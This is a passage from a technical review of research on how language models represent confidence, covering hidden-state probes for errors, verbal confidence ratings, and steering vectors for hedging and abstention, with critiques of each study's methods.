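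Inside the model, associated errors look much like correct answers. In both cases, information about the person flows strongly from the name to the last token in the middle layers, and the hidden states there become different for different people. By layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, the average cosine similarity between hidden states was about 0.2 within each of these groups, compared with about 0.5 for unassociated errors. In unassociated errors, little information about the person reaches the last token, so the hidden states mostly reflect the wording of the question, which is the same for everyone, and therefore form a separate cluster.

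The probes followed the same pattern. The table gives AUROCs for separating each type of error from correct answers, with balanced sets of examples.

| Method | LLaMA-3-8B, associated | LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
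| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Training a model to refuse had the same limits. After LLaMA-3-8B was trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training apparently taught it to detect when it lacked information about the person, but not to distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

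Cheang and colleagues infer that hidden states reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether the answer is true. Some of the similarity between correct answers and associated errors follows from how they defined associated errors, as errors that depend on the name as strongly as correct answers do. To check for this, they disturbed the hidden states at the name and at the last token instead of blocking attention, and this still affected both similarly.

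The high score for unassociated errors may also have little to do with truth. For LLaMA-3-8B, monthly visits to a person's Wikipedia page separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, without using the model. Much of the probe's success could come from detecting whether a person is famous, as with the features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2.

The probe's score of 0.69 on associated errors is still well above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72 across five random splits of the data. The hidden state contains some information about these errors, even where the answer's probability contains none.

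### How both results can hold

Probes do better on TruthfulQA than on the associated errors studied by Cheang and colleagues, even though popular misconceptions are also strong associations. The difference probably comes from the training data. Many texts debunk the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, so a model can learn both the misconception and that it is false. But hardly any text denies that someone was born on a particular wrong date, so a model that lacks the right date has nothing to compare the wrong one with.

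The tasks also differ. On TruthfulQA, the probe reads a complete answer, and the model has had several layers in which to connect the claim with what it has learned. Cheang and colleagues used the hidden state from while the model was producing its own answer. That state mostly reflects the recall process, which is the same whether the model retrieves the right fact or a related but wrong one.

On this account, a hidden state can signal an error when the model has some information that contradicts the answer, or when it has hardly any information about the subject. It can't signal an error that comes from a false or misapplied association if the model has no information contradicting it. Researchers could test this by combining two of the methods. They could divide associated errors by whether the model answers the same question correctly after a different prompt, as Simhi and colleagues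 did. If the account is correct, a probe should be much better at detecting the errors where the model can give the right answer.

### What probes add to the output

A probe can predict errors well without adding any information beyond what the model's output already shows. The table compares output measures with classifiers on hidden states, where both judged the same answers. *The Confidence Manifold* used the distance to the average hidden states of right and wrong answers here instead of a trained probe, which performs about equally well.

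| Study and model | Questions | Output measure | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.805 (entropy over options) | 0.787 |
| *The Confidence Manifold*, Qwen2-7B | SciQ | 0.952 (P(True)) | 0.967 |
| *The Confidence Manifold*, Qwen2-7B | FEVER | 0.931 (P(True)) | 0.963 |
| *The Confidence Manifold*, Qwen2-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.925 (P(True)) | 0.914 |
| *The Confidence Manifold*, Qwen2-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.477 (P(True)) | 0.929 |

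On ordinary questions, the output does about as well as the hidden states. The large gap on TruthfulQA is also less certain than it looks, because the paper elsewhere reports a score of 0.64 for P(True) on the same model and dataset.

The result for Llama-3.1-8B is impressive because it uses only three confounded features at layer 18, in the middle of the network, yet comes close to the final entropy at ranking answers by correctness. If the model answered only when the probability of being right, estimated from these features, was at least 60%, it would answer 53% of the questions and its accuracy would rise from 62% to 81%. When Patel and colleagues instead let the model choose "I don't know", accuracy rose to only 64%. They did not test abstaining when entropy was high, which would probably work at least as well as using the features, since entropy ranks the answers slightly better.

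The features could still add information despite their lower AUROC, because they could catch errors that entropy misses. Patel and colleagues did not test this by combining the two. In a similar comparison by Dakhmouche and colleagues, adding hidden states to the probability of the chosen option barely improved error detection for the same Llama model but improved it a great deal for Qwen3-8B, so the benefit depends on the model.

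These comparisons also favour the probes, which learn from labelled answers, while the entropy or P(True) baselines use no labels. Training a classifier on a single entropy value with the same labels would hardly change the result, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. But a classifier trained on all four option probabilities, or on the entropy at every token of an answer, could learn patterns that are lost in an average. Until a probe beats such a classifier, its advantage may only reflect its training on labels.

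Confident errors are the best test of whether hidden states add information beyond entropy, because entropy is little help in detecting them. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained a linear probe on layer 15 to decide when a model should abstain. The probe did almost as well on confident errors as on errors in general, while methods based on certainty caught many errors overall but did much worse on confident ones. The certainty methods were bound to do badly on these errors, since the researchers had selected them for their high certainty. That selection doesn't explain the probe's result, which fits the score of 0.69 on associated errors, where the probability of the answer was no better than chance.

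These probes were still trained on errors from the datasets used to test them. Simhi and colleagues found that a probe trained with one style of prompt worked nearly as well with another, but the questions came from the same source. A stronger test would be to match right and wrong answers on their output probabilities, train a probe on several datasets and test it on a new dataset.

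## How does a model arrive at the confidence it states?

A model asked how sure it is of an answer might work out its confidence at that moment by going back over the question and answer, or it might retrieve an estimate it formed while processing the answer. Experiments on Gemma 3 27B favour retrieval, because a hidden state just after the answer influences the rating the model gives later. It is less clear what that state represents. Stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will keep its answer than of whether the answer is right.

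The three main studies share a first author, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, and most of their evidence about activations comes from Google's Gemma models.

### Following confidence through the prompt

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call the two possibilities just-in-time computation and cached retrieval. They had Gemma 3 27B answer TriviaQA questions, then showed it each question with its own answer and asked for one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In this prompt, a newline comes right after the answer, followed by more than a hundred tokens of instructions and a final colon, after which the model gives its rating. The ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

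The request for a rating comes after the newline, so the hidden state at the newline cannot depend on it. If changing this state changes the rating, the model must have computed something relevant before the request. However, the prompt opens by introducing an answer that the model gave earlier, so this state may differ from the one that forms when the model answers an ordinary question.

The researchers steered the model by adding multiples of the difference in mean activations between 25 correct answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers rated "No chance". For patching, they erased the answer by replacing its token embeddings with averages, then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer. They also replaced single hidden states with averages and blocked attention between chosen positions.

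Steering, patching and averaging activations at the colon, the last token before the answer, had no detectable effect on the rating. A linear probe at the colon predicted stated confidence with an R² of about 0.2, compared with about 0.75 at the newline. The colon's final hidden state produces the probabilities of the first answer token, so Kumaran and colleagues infer that the rating is not a readout of the signals that generated the answer. But this test doesn't cover the hidden states within a multi-token answer, which produce the probabilities of its later tokens.

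Within the answer, steering worked at the last token but not at the first. Erasing the whole answer reduced high ratings to the lowest class. The effect at the last token is hard to interpret, because that token's hidden state could affect the rating just by carrying information about what the answer is.

The newline avoids some of this problem because it isn't part of the answer. Steering at the newline was most effective in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Restoring its hidden state at layer 25 recovered 24% of the confidence lost by erasing the answer, while restoring the state of the token after it recovered none. Replacing the newline's state with an average also disrupted the ratings. Probes could decode confidence from the token after the newline too, although changing that token's state had no effect.

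At the final colon, steering was most effective in layers 30 to 35, and patching in late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence. That recovery is expected, since the hidden state there directly produces the rating. The newline's influence appears in earlier layers than the colon's, which is better evidence for retrieval.

The researchers also copied the newline's hidden state from one question to another. Copying the state from a low-rated answer to a high-rated one lowered the rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between answers with similar ratings had smaller effects. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline stores confidence and not just content that correlates with it. However, the copied state contains everything the model has computed by that point. This could include how obscure the subject is, which would affect the rating in the same direction.

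### How much goes through the newline?

Blocking attention shows which tokens the rating depends on. The table gives the share of ratings that changed. As a baseline, blocking the final colon's attention to the token after the newline changed about 10% of ratings. The short prompt asked for a digit from 0 to 9 and had far fewer tokens between the newline and the final colon.

| Prompt | Blocked attention | Ratings changed |
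|---|---|---|
| Long | Final colon to question and answer | About 10% |
| Long | Final colon to newline | No effect beyond the baseline |
| Long | All later tokens to newline | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens to the answer | 70% |
| Long | All later tokens except the newline to the answer | 40% |
| Short | Final colon to question and answer | About 10% |
| Short | Final colon to newline | Up to about 21% |
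| Short | Newline to answer | About 20% |

The final colon evidently doesn't need direct access to the question and answer. In the long prompt, the model could still compute its confidence only when asked, because the instruction tokens could process the answer and pass the result to the colon. The short prompt has fewer tokens that could do this, and its colon does retrieve some information from the newline.

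But other tokens normally contribute too. When the newline was the only later token that could read the answer, 40% of the ratings in the long prompt still changed. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one. The table supports a substantial role for the newline more clearly than a dominant one.

The newline also influenced ratings in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale from 0 to 100, and on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping the newline's hidden state affected the ratings, but replacing it with an average did not disrupt them. The chain of thought contained similar information, which the model could have used instead.

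### More than the answer's token probabilities

The researchers tested whether the newline stores only a summary of how probable the answer's tokens were. They predicted stated confidence from six summaries of the tokens' log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, the six summaries gave an R² of 0.10. Adding the newline's hidden state at layer 40 increased R² by 0.38.

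The increase is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The main text presents 0.38 as the total variance the newline explains, while the appendix defines it as the increase. The figure of 0.75 for the newline alone comes from a regression with a separately chosen penalty on large weights, so the result probably depends on how the regression is fitted. Layer 40 also comes after the layers where changing the newline had the most effect, so some of the information there may not affect the rating.

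Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Other explanations are possible because the six summaries cover only the tokens the model chose. They omit token entropy, which also depends on how the remaining probability was spread, as well as semantic entropy and the familiarity of the subject. Any of these could help predict the rating without a separate evaluation of the answer.

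The extra information in stated confidence does not make it a better guide to correctness than the log-probability of the answer tokens. The mean log-probability explained only 8% of the variance in the confidence ratings, but it predicted correctness slightly better than they did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

### Two kinds of confidence before the answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models act on their confidence. The researchers turned SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into a multiple-choice test. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B first had to choose one of four options. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, after adjusting the temperature so that probabilities matched accuracy better. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to state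 their confidence using the same ten classes as before.

They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its token-probability confidence from the first round predicted abstention much better than question difficulty. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. In all four models, stated confidence added independent information about abstention, even though it was worse than token-probability confidence at separating right from wrong answers. The two kinds of confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

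GPT-4o also responded to explicit thresholds. When the prompt told it to abstain below a given confidence, it abstained more often as the threshold rose. But it was cautious, and at a confidence of 80% it still abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%.

To test whether the two measures have a common source, the researchers trained probes on Gemma's hidden state at the last token before its first-round answer.

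| Quantity predicted | R² from the hidden state | Increase over the other confidence measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Adding either confidence measure to the hidden state raised the R² for predicting the other by no more than 0.003. By subtraction, each measure alone explains only about 0.12 of the other's variance. If the hidden state contained only a single confidence signal, and the noise in each measure were independent, the shared variance would be the product of the two R² values, 0.39 × 0.58, or about 0.23. The actual overlap is roughly half that, which is good evidence that the hidden state contains at least two components related to confidence.

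These components contain little information about correctness. A probe on the same hidden state predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, close to the 0.62 for token-probability confidence. However, the paper's supplement gives 0.81 for Gemma's token-probability confidence, so it is unclear how weak this measure is. Probes at the last token of the question, before the options, predicted almost none of the variation in either kind of confidence, so the confidence signals emerge as the model reads the options.

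### Steering the decision to abstain

In the round with the fifth option, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma at the last token of the prompt. They first measured the model's margin in favour of answering:

margin = probability of the best real option − probability of abstaining

The steering vector was the difference in means between 25 answers with a high margin and 25 with a low one, all of them correct. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, because it attempted more questions.

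The effect is large, but the vector was built partly from the outcome. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever the margin was negative. A direction that raises the margin will therefore reduce abstention even if it represents only a preference against option 5, the choice to abstain, and not how likely an answer is to be right.

The same problem affects the mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among its possible causes. It attributed 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the other options and 26.2% to a change in the decision rule. But that shift is a change in the margin, whose sign determines whether the model abstains. Steering with a vector taken from prompts without an option to abstain would better test whether confidence drives the decision.

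### Does the state before the answer matter?

The two studies' findings seem to conflict about the last token before the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that it had no effect on stated confidence, but Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found two confidence signals there and changed the model's behaviour by steering at that token.

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Before the model writes the first token of an open answer, much of that answer may still be undecided. In the multiple-choice task, it has already read every possible answer and is about to name one with a single token. Its hidden state at that point should therefore contain more information about how the options compare, which fits the higher R² for stated confidence (0.39 compared with about 0.2).

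In the multiple-choice study, the hidden state also came from the prompt that asked for an answer, while the rating came from a separate prompt. Both depend on the same question and options, so the hidden state can predict the rating without directly influencing it.

The steering experiments also differed in which output they changed. In the abstention study, the steered token was the last one before the decision, so its hidden state directly produced it. The closest equivalent in the TriviaQA study is the final colon before the rating, where steering also worked. The colon before the answer was much further from the rating, and the prompt already contained the answer, so steering there could not change which answer the model rated.

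These results are compatible because the model can have signals related to confidence before it answers, use them to choose an answer or abstain, and still base its later rating mainly on a state that forms after the answer. The missing experiment would intervene on the pre-answer state in a multiple-choice prompt and measure the effect on the later rating. The multiple-choice replication in the TriviaQA study intervened only at the newline and the token after it.

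### Commitment or correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated the answer from the decision to stand by it. In the first phase, a model answers a question and then states its confidence in a separate prompt, with no mention of abstaining. In the second, it sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. For each confidence measure, the study computes

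decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means the measure predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B took multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Stated confidence in the ten classes had a positive gap in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 0.13, compared with 0.018 for token-probability confidence. Stated confidence also had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset.

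Stated confidence can predict abstention better than correctness even if it is just a poor estimate of correctness. If the model abstains whenever this estimate is below a threshold, the estimate will predict abstention perfectly, however often it is wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token-probability confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of token-probability confidence that stated confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

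The paper argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, this remainder would be noise and predict neither outcome. But noise in the estimate would also affect any decision based on it. Suppose two answers both have a token-probability confidence of 0.6, and random errors make the stated confidence 0.5 for one and 0.7 for the other. If the model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 0.6, it withholds the first answer and gives the second. The errors then predict the decision perfectly, although they contain no information about which answer is right.

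So the test doesn't show whether the models use a separate signal for commitment or an estimate of correctness whose errors carry over into the decision. The second phase may just ask for confidence again with only two possible ratings, since both prompts show the model its earlier answer. Two reports of the same flawed estimate would agree with each other more than with the truth. In either case, stated confidence predicts what these models will do better than it predicts whether they are right.

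### The state after the answer in Gemma 4

Probes on Gemma 4 31B also predicted the model's later decision to commit to its answer or abstain better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran used the hidden state just after the answer, before the model received the request to make that decision. At layer 38, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than a combination of token-probability confidence and two forms of stated confidence. A probe for correctness reached about 0.66. At the last token of the question, the highest scores were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appeared after the question.

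The cosine between the two probes' weights was −0.01. This is close to what unrelated vectors would give, as is the low cosine that Miao and Ungar report between stated confidence and accuracy. The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is better evidence that no single signal in the hidden state predicts both outcomes equally well.

The steering test used vectors from the first phase so that they would not encode the option to abstain. The first vector was the difference in average hidden state between the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. The second used token-probability confidence instead. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40. Kumaran removed the stated-confidence vector's component along the token-probability vector.

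He added the result, v′, at the last token of the decision prompt. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention more than steering towards high confidence reduced it, probably because Gemma 4 already abstained on only about 15% of questions. The token-probability vector, with its overlap removed in the same way, also changed abstention, so a direction specific to stated confidence can affect the decision but isn't the only one that can.

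Both vectors changed the same behaviour, so this is not a double dissociation. Making the vectors perpendicular doesn't make the quantities independent, and adding v′ could still change the output of a probe for token-probability confidence. A stronger test would measure stated confidence, option probabilities and abstention under each vector, and check whether v′ changes stated confidence without changing the option probabilities.

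Kumaran did not run this steering test on Gemma 3 27B, where the two original vectors had a cosine of about 0.80 at layer 32. Some overlap is expected, because a difference in means also picks up correlated quantities. With only two coordinates of equal variance and a correlation of 0.35, the cosine would be 0.62. The higher value in Gemma 3 suggests that its two kinds of confidence may share more of their representation than in this simple case.

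## Do stated confidence and internal accuracy lie in different directions?

A language model's stated confidence is often only weakly related to its accuracy, even when a probe can predict that accuracy from the model's hidden states. Miao and Ungar attribute this to the directions that represent stated confidence and accuracy, which they report are nearly perpendicular. Some of their tests suggest that the two depend on largely separate information, but the angle itself is weak evidence because it changes with the prompt and with the method used to find the directions.

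### The verbal uncertainty feature

An earlier study, *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025), looked at verbal hedging instead of numerical ratings. It defines an answer's verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is more uncertain than "Bournemouth". The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the listener to score several sampled answers to each question, then averaged the scores.

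They then took the hidden state at the last token of each question, averaged it over the questions with the most hedged answers, and subtracted the average for the least hedged ones. They did this for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Adding this vector, which they call the verbal uncertainty feature, made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. The vector from TriviaQA also changed hedging on two other sets of factual questions.

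Hedging followed semantic entropy only loosely. The table gives the correlation between the two before any steering.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Some of the low values come from refusals. If a model replies "I don't know" in every sample, all its answers have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero even though verbal uncertainty is at its highest. Llama-3.1-8B refused 43% of the PopQA questions but only 5% of the TriviaQA ones.

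Ji and colleagues also used the mismatch to predict errors. Averaged over the three smaller models and three datasets, a classifier using semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.67, and adding verbal uncertainty raised it to 0.72. The gain was at most 0.03 on TriviaQA but 0.05 to 0.22 on PopQA. Refusals probably account for much of this difference too, because the study counted them as non-errors and they are easy to identify from verbal uncertainty.

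### Steering the model to hedge

The steering method adds the feature to answers that a detector flags as likely errors. Its strength depends on how far semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, exceeds verbal uncertainty:

α = semantic entropy − verbal uncertainty, with a minimum of 0 and a fixed maximum

Confident errors fell by 29.6% in relative terms. Averaged over the three smaller models and Llama-3.1-70B, they fell from 39% to 27% of all answers, while correct answers fell only from 48% to 47%. Slightly more than half of the reduction came from refusals, and the rest came from wrong answers that the models now hedged.

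A control on Llama-3.1-8B with random vectors of similar size shows that part of the effect does not depend on the direction. The table gives the share of answers that were confident errors.

| Dataset | No steering | Random vectors | Verbal uncertainty feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

Random vectors achieved about 43% of the reduction on average. However, they raised the average verbal uncertainty of wrong answers only from 0.49 to 0.50, while the feature raised it to 0.61. The direction therefore controls hedging. Verbal uncertainty correlates only loosely with semantic entropy, but that is a relationship between two measurements and doesn't show whether the activations represent them along different directions.

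### Two probes from two prompts

Miao and Ungar compared directions explicitly. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on four datasets: MATH (a set of competition problems), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They used three prompts:

- The correctness prompt asks for a solution and doesn't mention confidence.
- The confidence prompt asks the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that it can solve the problem, without solving it.
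- The joint prompt asks for the rating first and then the solution.

One paper measured empirical accuracy over 50 samples per question. It trained two ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. The first predicted accuracy from hidden states of the correctness prompt, and the second predicted stated confidence from hidden states of the confidence prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the R² on test questions reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence, and the cosine between the two sets of weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The paper reports the same pattern for all three model families.

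Unrelated vectors would have a similar cosine, so the cosine can't show whether the representations are separate or the comparison is poor. The comparison is also uneven, because the hidden states come from the last token of each prompt and the prompts end at different points. The confidence prompt ends with "Confidence:", where the model is about to write a number, while the correctness prompt ends with a line about the format of the final answer, where the model is about to begin a solution. This difference alone could make the weights differ, much as the entropy curves of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were nearly perpendicular for its own text and for other text.

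The two quantities may concern different things. The confidence prompt elicits a forecast before the model has an answer, whereas in Gemma 3 27B the rating of a finished answer depends on a state that forms after that answer.

Miao and Ungar also computed difference-in-means directions. With the confidence prompt, the cosine between the directions for confidence and accuracy rose to +0.26 at layer 21. Ridge regression shows why the two methods can disagree. Its weights are

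w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹c

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, c lists how strongly each coordinate varies with the target, I is the identity matrix and λ is the size of the penalty. With λ near zero, w is an ordinary probe. With a very large λ, it points along c, which for a yes/no target is the difference in means. In the earlier example with two coordinates and a correlation of 0.8, the cosine between the weights is 0 without a penalty but already 0.87 with λ = 1. The angle therefore depends partly on a setting that the researchers chose to improve prediction.

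A low cosine is more convincing when a second test supports it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compared two probes on the same hidden states, one predicting whether the model would judge its answer to be right and the other predicting P(IK). Their cosine was 0.007. The first probe also improved predictions of whether the model would change its answer. Adding it to P(IK), stated confidence, the model's actual judgement and the average log-probability of the answer raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958, so it contained information that the other measures lacked.

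### Removing whole subspaces

The appendix to Miao and Ungar's paper has stronger evidence than the cosines. It describes four tests on "matched activations", presumably the same hidden states for both quantities. The researchers first reduced the hidden states to 200 dimensions, which kept over 96% of their variance. For each quantity, they then trained a ridge regression, removed its direction, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until they had ten directions.

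The first test measured principal angles, which extend the angle between two vectors to two subspaces. The average angle was between 76.0° and 79.6°, close to the 79.1° average for random subspaces, so this result has the same weakness as the low cosine. The smallest angle was 56.8° in one early layer and above 62° in later ones. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space would have a smallest angle of roughly 65°, so the closest directions may be slightly more aligned than they would be by chance.

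The other tests measured shared information instead of angles. Using five directions per quantity, the researchers looked for the weighted sums of each subspace's coordinates that correlate most strongly on test questions. The correlation was 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers and at most 0.40 in any layer. Directions for one quantity explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other.

Deleting the subspaces gave the clearest result:

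| Subspace removed | Share of R² left for stated confidence | Share of R² left for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96–99% | About 0% |
| Stated confidence | About 0% | 72–96% |

Stated confidence hardly depends on the directions that predict accuracy. But removing the directions that predict stated confidence lowers the R² of the accuracy probes by up to 28% in some layers, so the two are only partly separate. The accuracy probes explained roughly 20% to 30% of the variance here, compared with up to 55% in the main test. A control that removed ten other directions with equal variance would show how much of the loss is specific to stated confidence.

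### Reasoning contamination

With the joint prompt, the cosine between the difference-in-means directions fell to −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect. They suggest that solving a problem activates directions for effort, which then serve as a signal of engagement and raise the model's confidence on the problems that are hardest for it.

But the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the paper uses hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning that could contaminate them. The prompts also end differently, since only the confidence prompt stops at "Confidence:".

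The change in sign may reflect only a difference in the ratings. If the hidden state had just two coordinates, one for each quantity, with equal variance and correlation r, the cosine between the difference-in-means directions would be 2r/(1 + r²). A cosine of +0.26 would correspond to a correlation of 0.13, and −0.63 to −0.35. So the cosine could change this much because the joint prompt produced higher ratings on harder problems, even if the model represented both quantities as before.

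In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons before it gives a confidence rating. Longer reasoning correlated with lower confidence (−0.36 after controlling for difficulty). Cacioli considers this consistent with reasoning contamination, but we should expect a positive correlation if effort inflated confidence. Cacioli also gives the simpler explanation that hard questions need more tokens and receive lower ratings.

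### Steering the stated number

To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar added notes to the confidence prompt, including one that described the model as extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities and one that described it as a capable problem solver. For each question, they took the average hidden state for ratings above 75% and subtracted the average for ratings below 25%. They then averaged these differences over questions. The table gives the mean stated confidence with strong downward steering, no steering, and strong upward steering. The strongest vectors were three quarters as long as the average hidden state.

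| Model | MATH | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 / 45 / 86 | 18 / 48 / 88 | 39 / 52 / 86 | 19 / 49 / 88 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 / 65 / 99 | 35 / 56 / 95 | 24 / 54 / 93 | 26 / 60 / 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 / 66 / 93 | 46 / 61 / 68 | 53 / 60 / 64 | 62 / 67 / 77 |

A vector built only from MATH also worked on the other datasets, though weakly for Qwen, and vectors from base models changed the ratings of the instruction-tuned versions. However, the unsteered ratings are inconsistent between tables. Llama's average on MMLU is 48.5% in one and 18.7% in another.

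General disruption would not easily produce such large effects in both directions. It is less clear what the vector represents, because the ratings compared for each question differ mainly in the framing of the prompt, although the paper says that the comparison controls for framing. The vector may therefore represent an instruction to sound cautious or confident. Comparing ratings of the same question also removes differences in difficulty, so we should expect such a vector to contain little information about accuracy.

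Miao and Ungar don't report a control experiment with random directions. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compared an ambiguity direction with 20 random directions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The ambiguity direction improved calibration more than most of the random directions in some settings, but not consistently across datasets and ways of asking for confidence.

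The study also doesn't show a double dissociation, in which steering along either direction changes one quantity and leaves the other unchanged. With the confidence prompt, the model doesn't solve the problem, so steering can't affect its accuracy. With the joint prompt, stronger steering of the confidence rating reduced accuracy more. That could mean that the two quantities share a direction, or only that large vectors disrupt problem solving. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help to tell which. The study didn't include steering along the accuracy direction to test whether stated confidence stayed the same.

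### Correcting the number with a probe

Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to choose a separate steering strength for each question. The probe predicts the model's accuracy, and they apply the strength that on average produces a matching confidence rating. On MATH, this reduced expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. They describe this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, but the reductions calculated from these figures are 3.4- to 10.6-fold.

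The ratings also improved for individual questions, with the average error per question falling from between 20 and 40 points to between 9 and 12. But the information comes from the probe, which learned from labelled answers, so reporting the probe's prediction directly might work just as well. The result shows that steering can make a model write a chosen number, which steering would do whatever the angle between the two directions.

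### Ratings that hardly vary

Stated confidence may fail to follow accuracy because it hardly varies. Cacioli tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 TriviaQA questions, and on average 91.7% of their confidence ratings were 95% or higher. A direction fitted to such ratings depends on a few answers with unusual ratings, and it would have a low cosine similarity with almost any other direction.

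*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), a pre-registered study of Gemma 3 4B, found that 97.7% of the model's confidence ratings were at the top of the scale. The ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for first-token entropy and 0.619 to 0.837 for linear probes at six combinations of layer and position. The hidden states contained much more information about correctness than the ratings did.

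Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to state the share of ten samples that were right. The pre-registered version kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all its training targets were high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. A later version without this filter reached 0.774, while training on shuffled targets gave 0.501. The unfiltered version was not pre-registered, the model used almost only two ratings, 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The result still suggests that training can change the gap between internal information and stated confidence. Comparing the two directions before and after such training would show whether they move closer together.

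The ceiling can't fully explain the result for base Qwen2.5-7B, because a probe can reach an R² of 0.85 only if the ratings vary predictably. The source of that variation is unclear. The appendix lists a target range of 95–100% for the prompt without a note, based on a pilot with the same model, which is hard to reconcile with unsteered averages of 60% to 67%.

Stated confidence can be unreliable even when it varies. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a forecasting model, EF-8B, whose forecasts came true 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. Its expected calibration error was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe.

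The ceiling also occurs in larger models. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B for a number, it rated its confidence at 100 on more than 98% of MMLU-Pro questions, but its choices among ten verbal classes on the same questions still helped predict when it would abstain.

### The wording of the request

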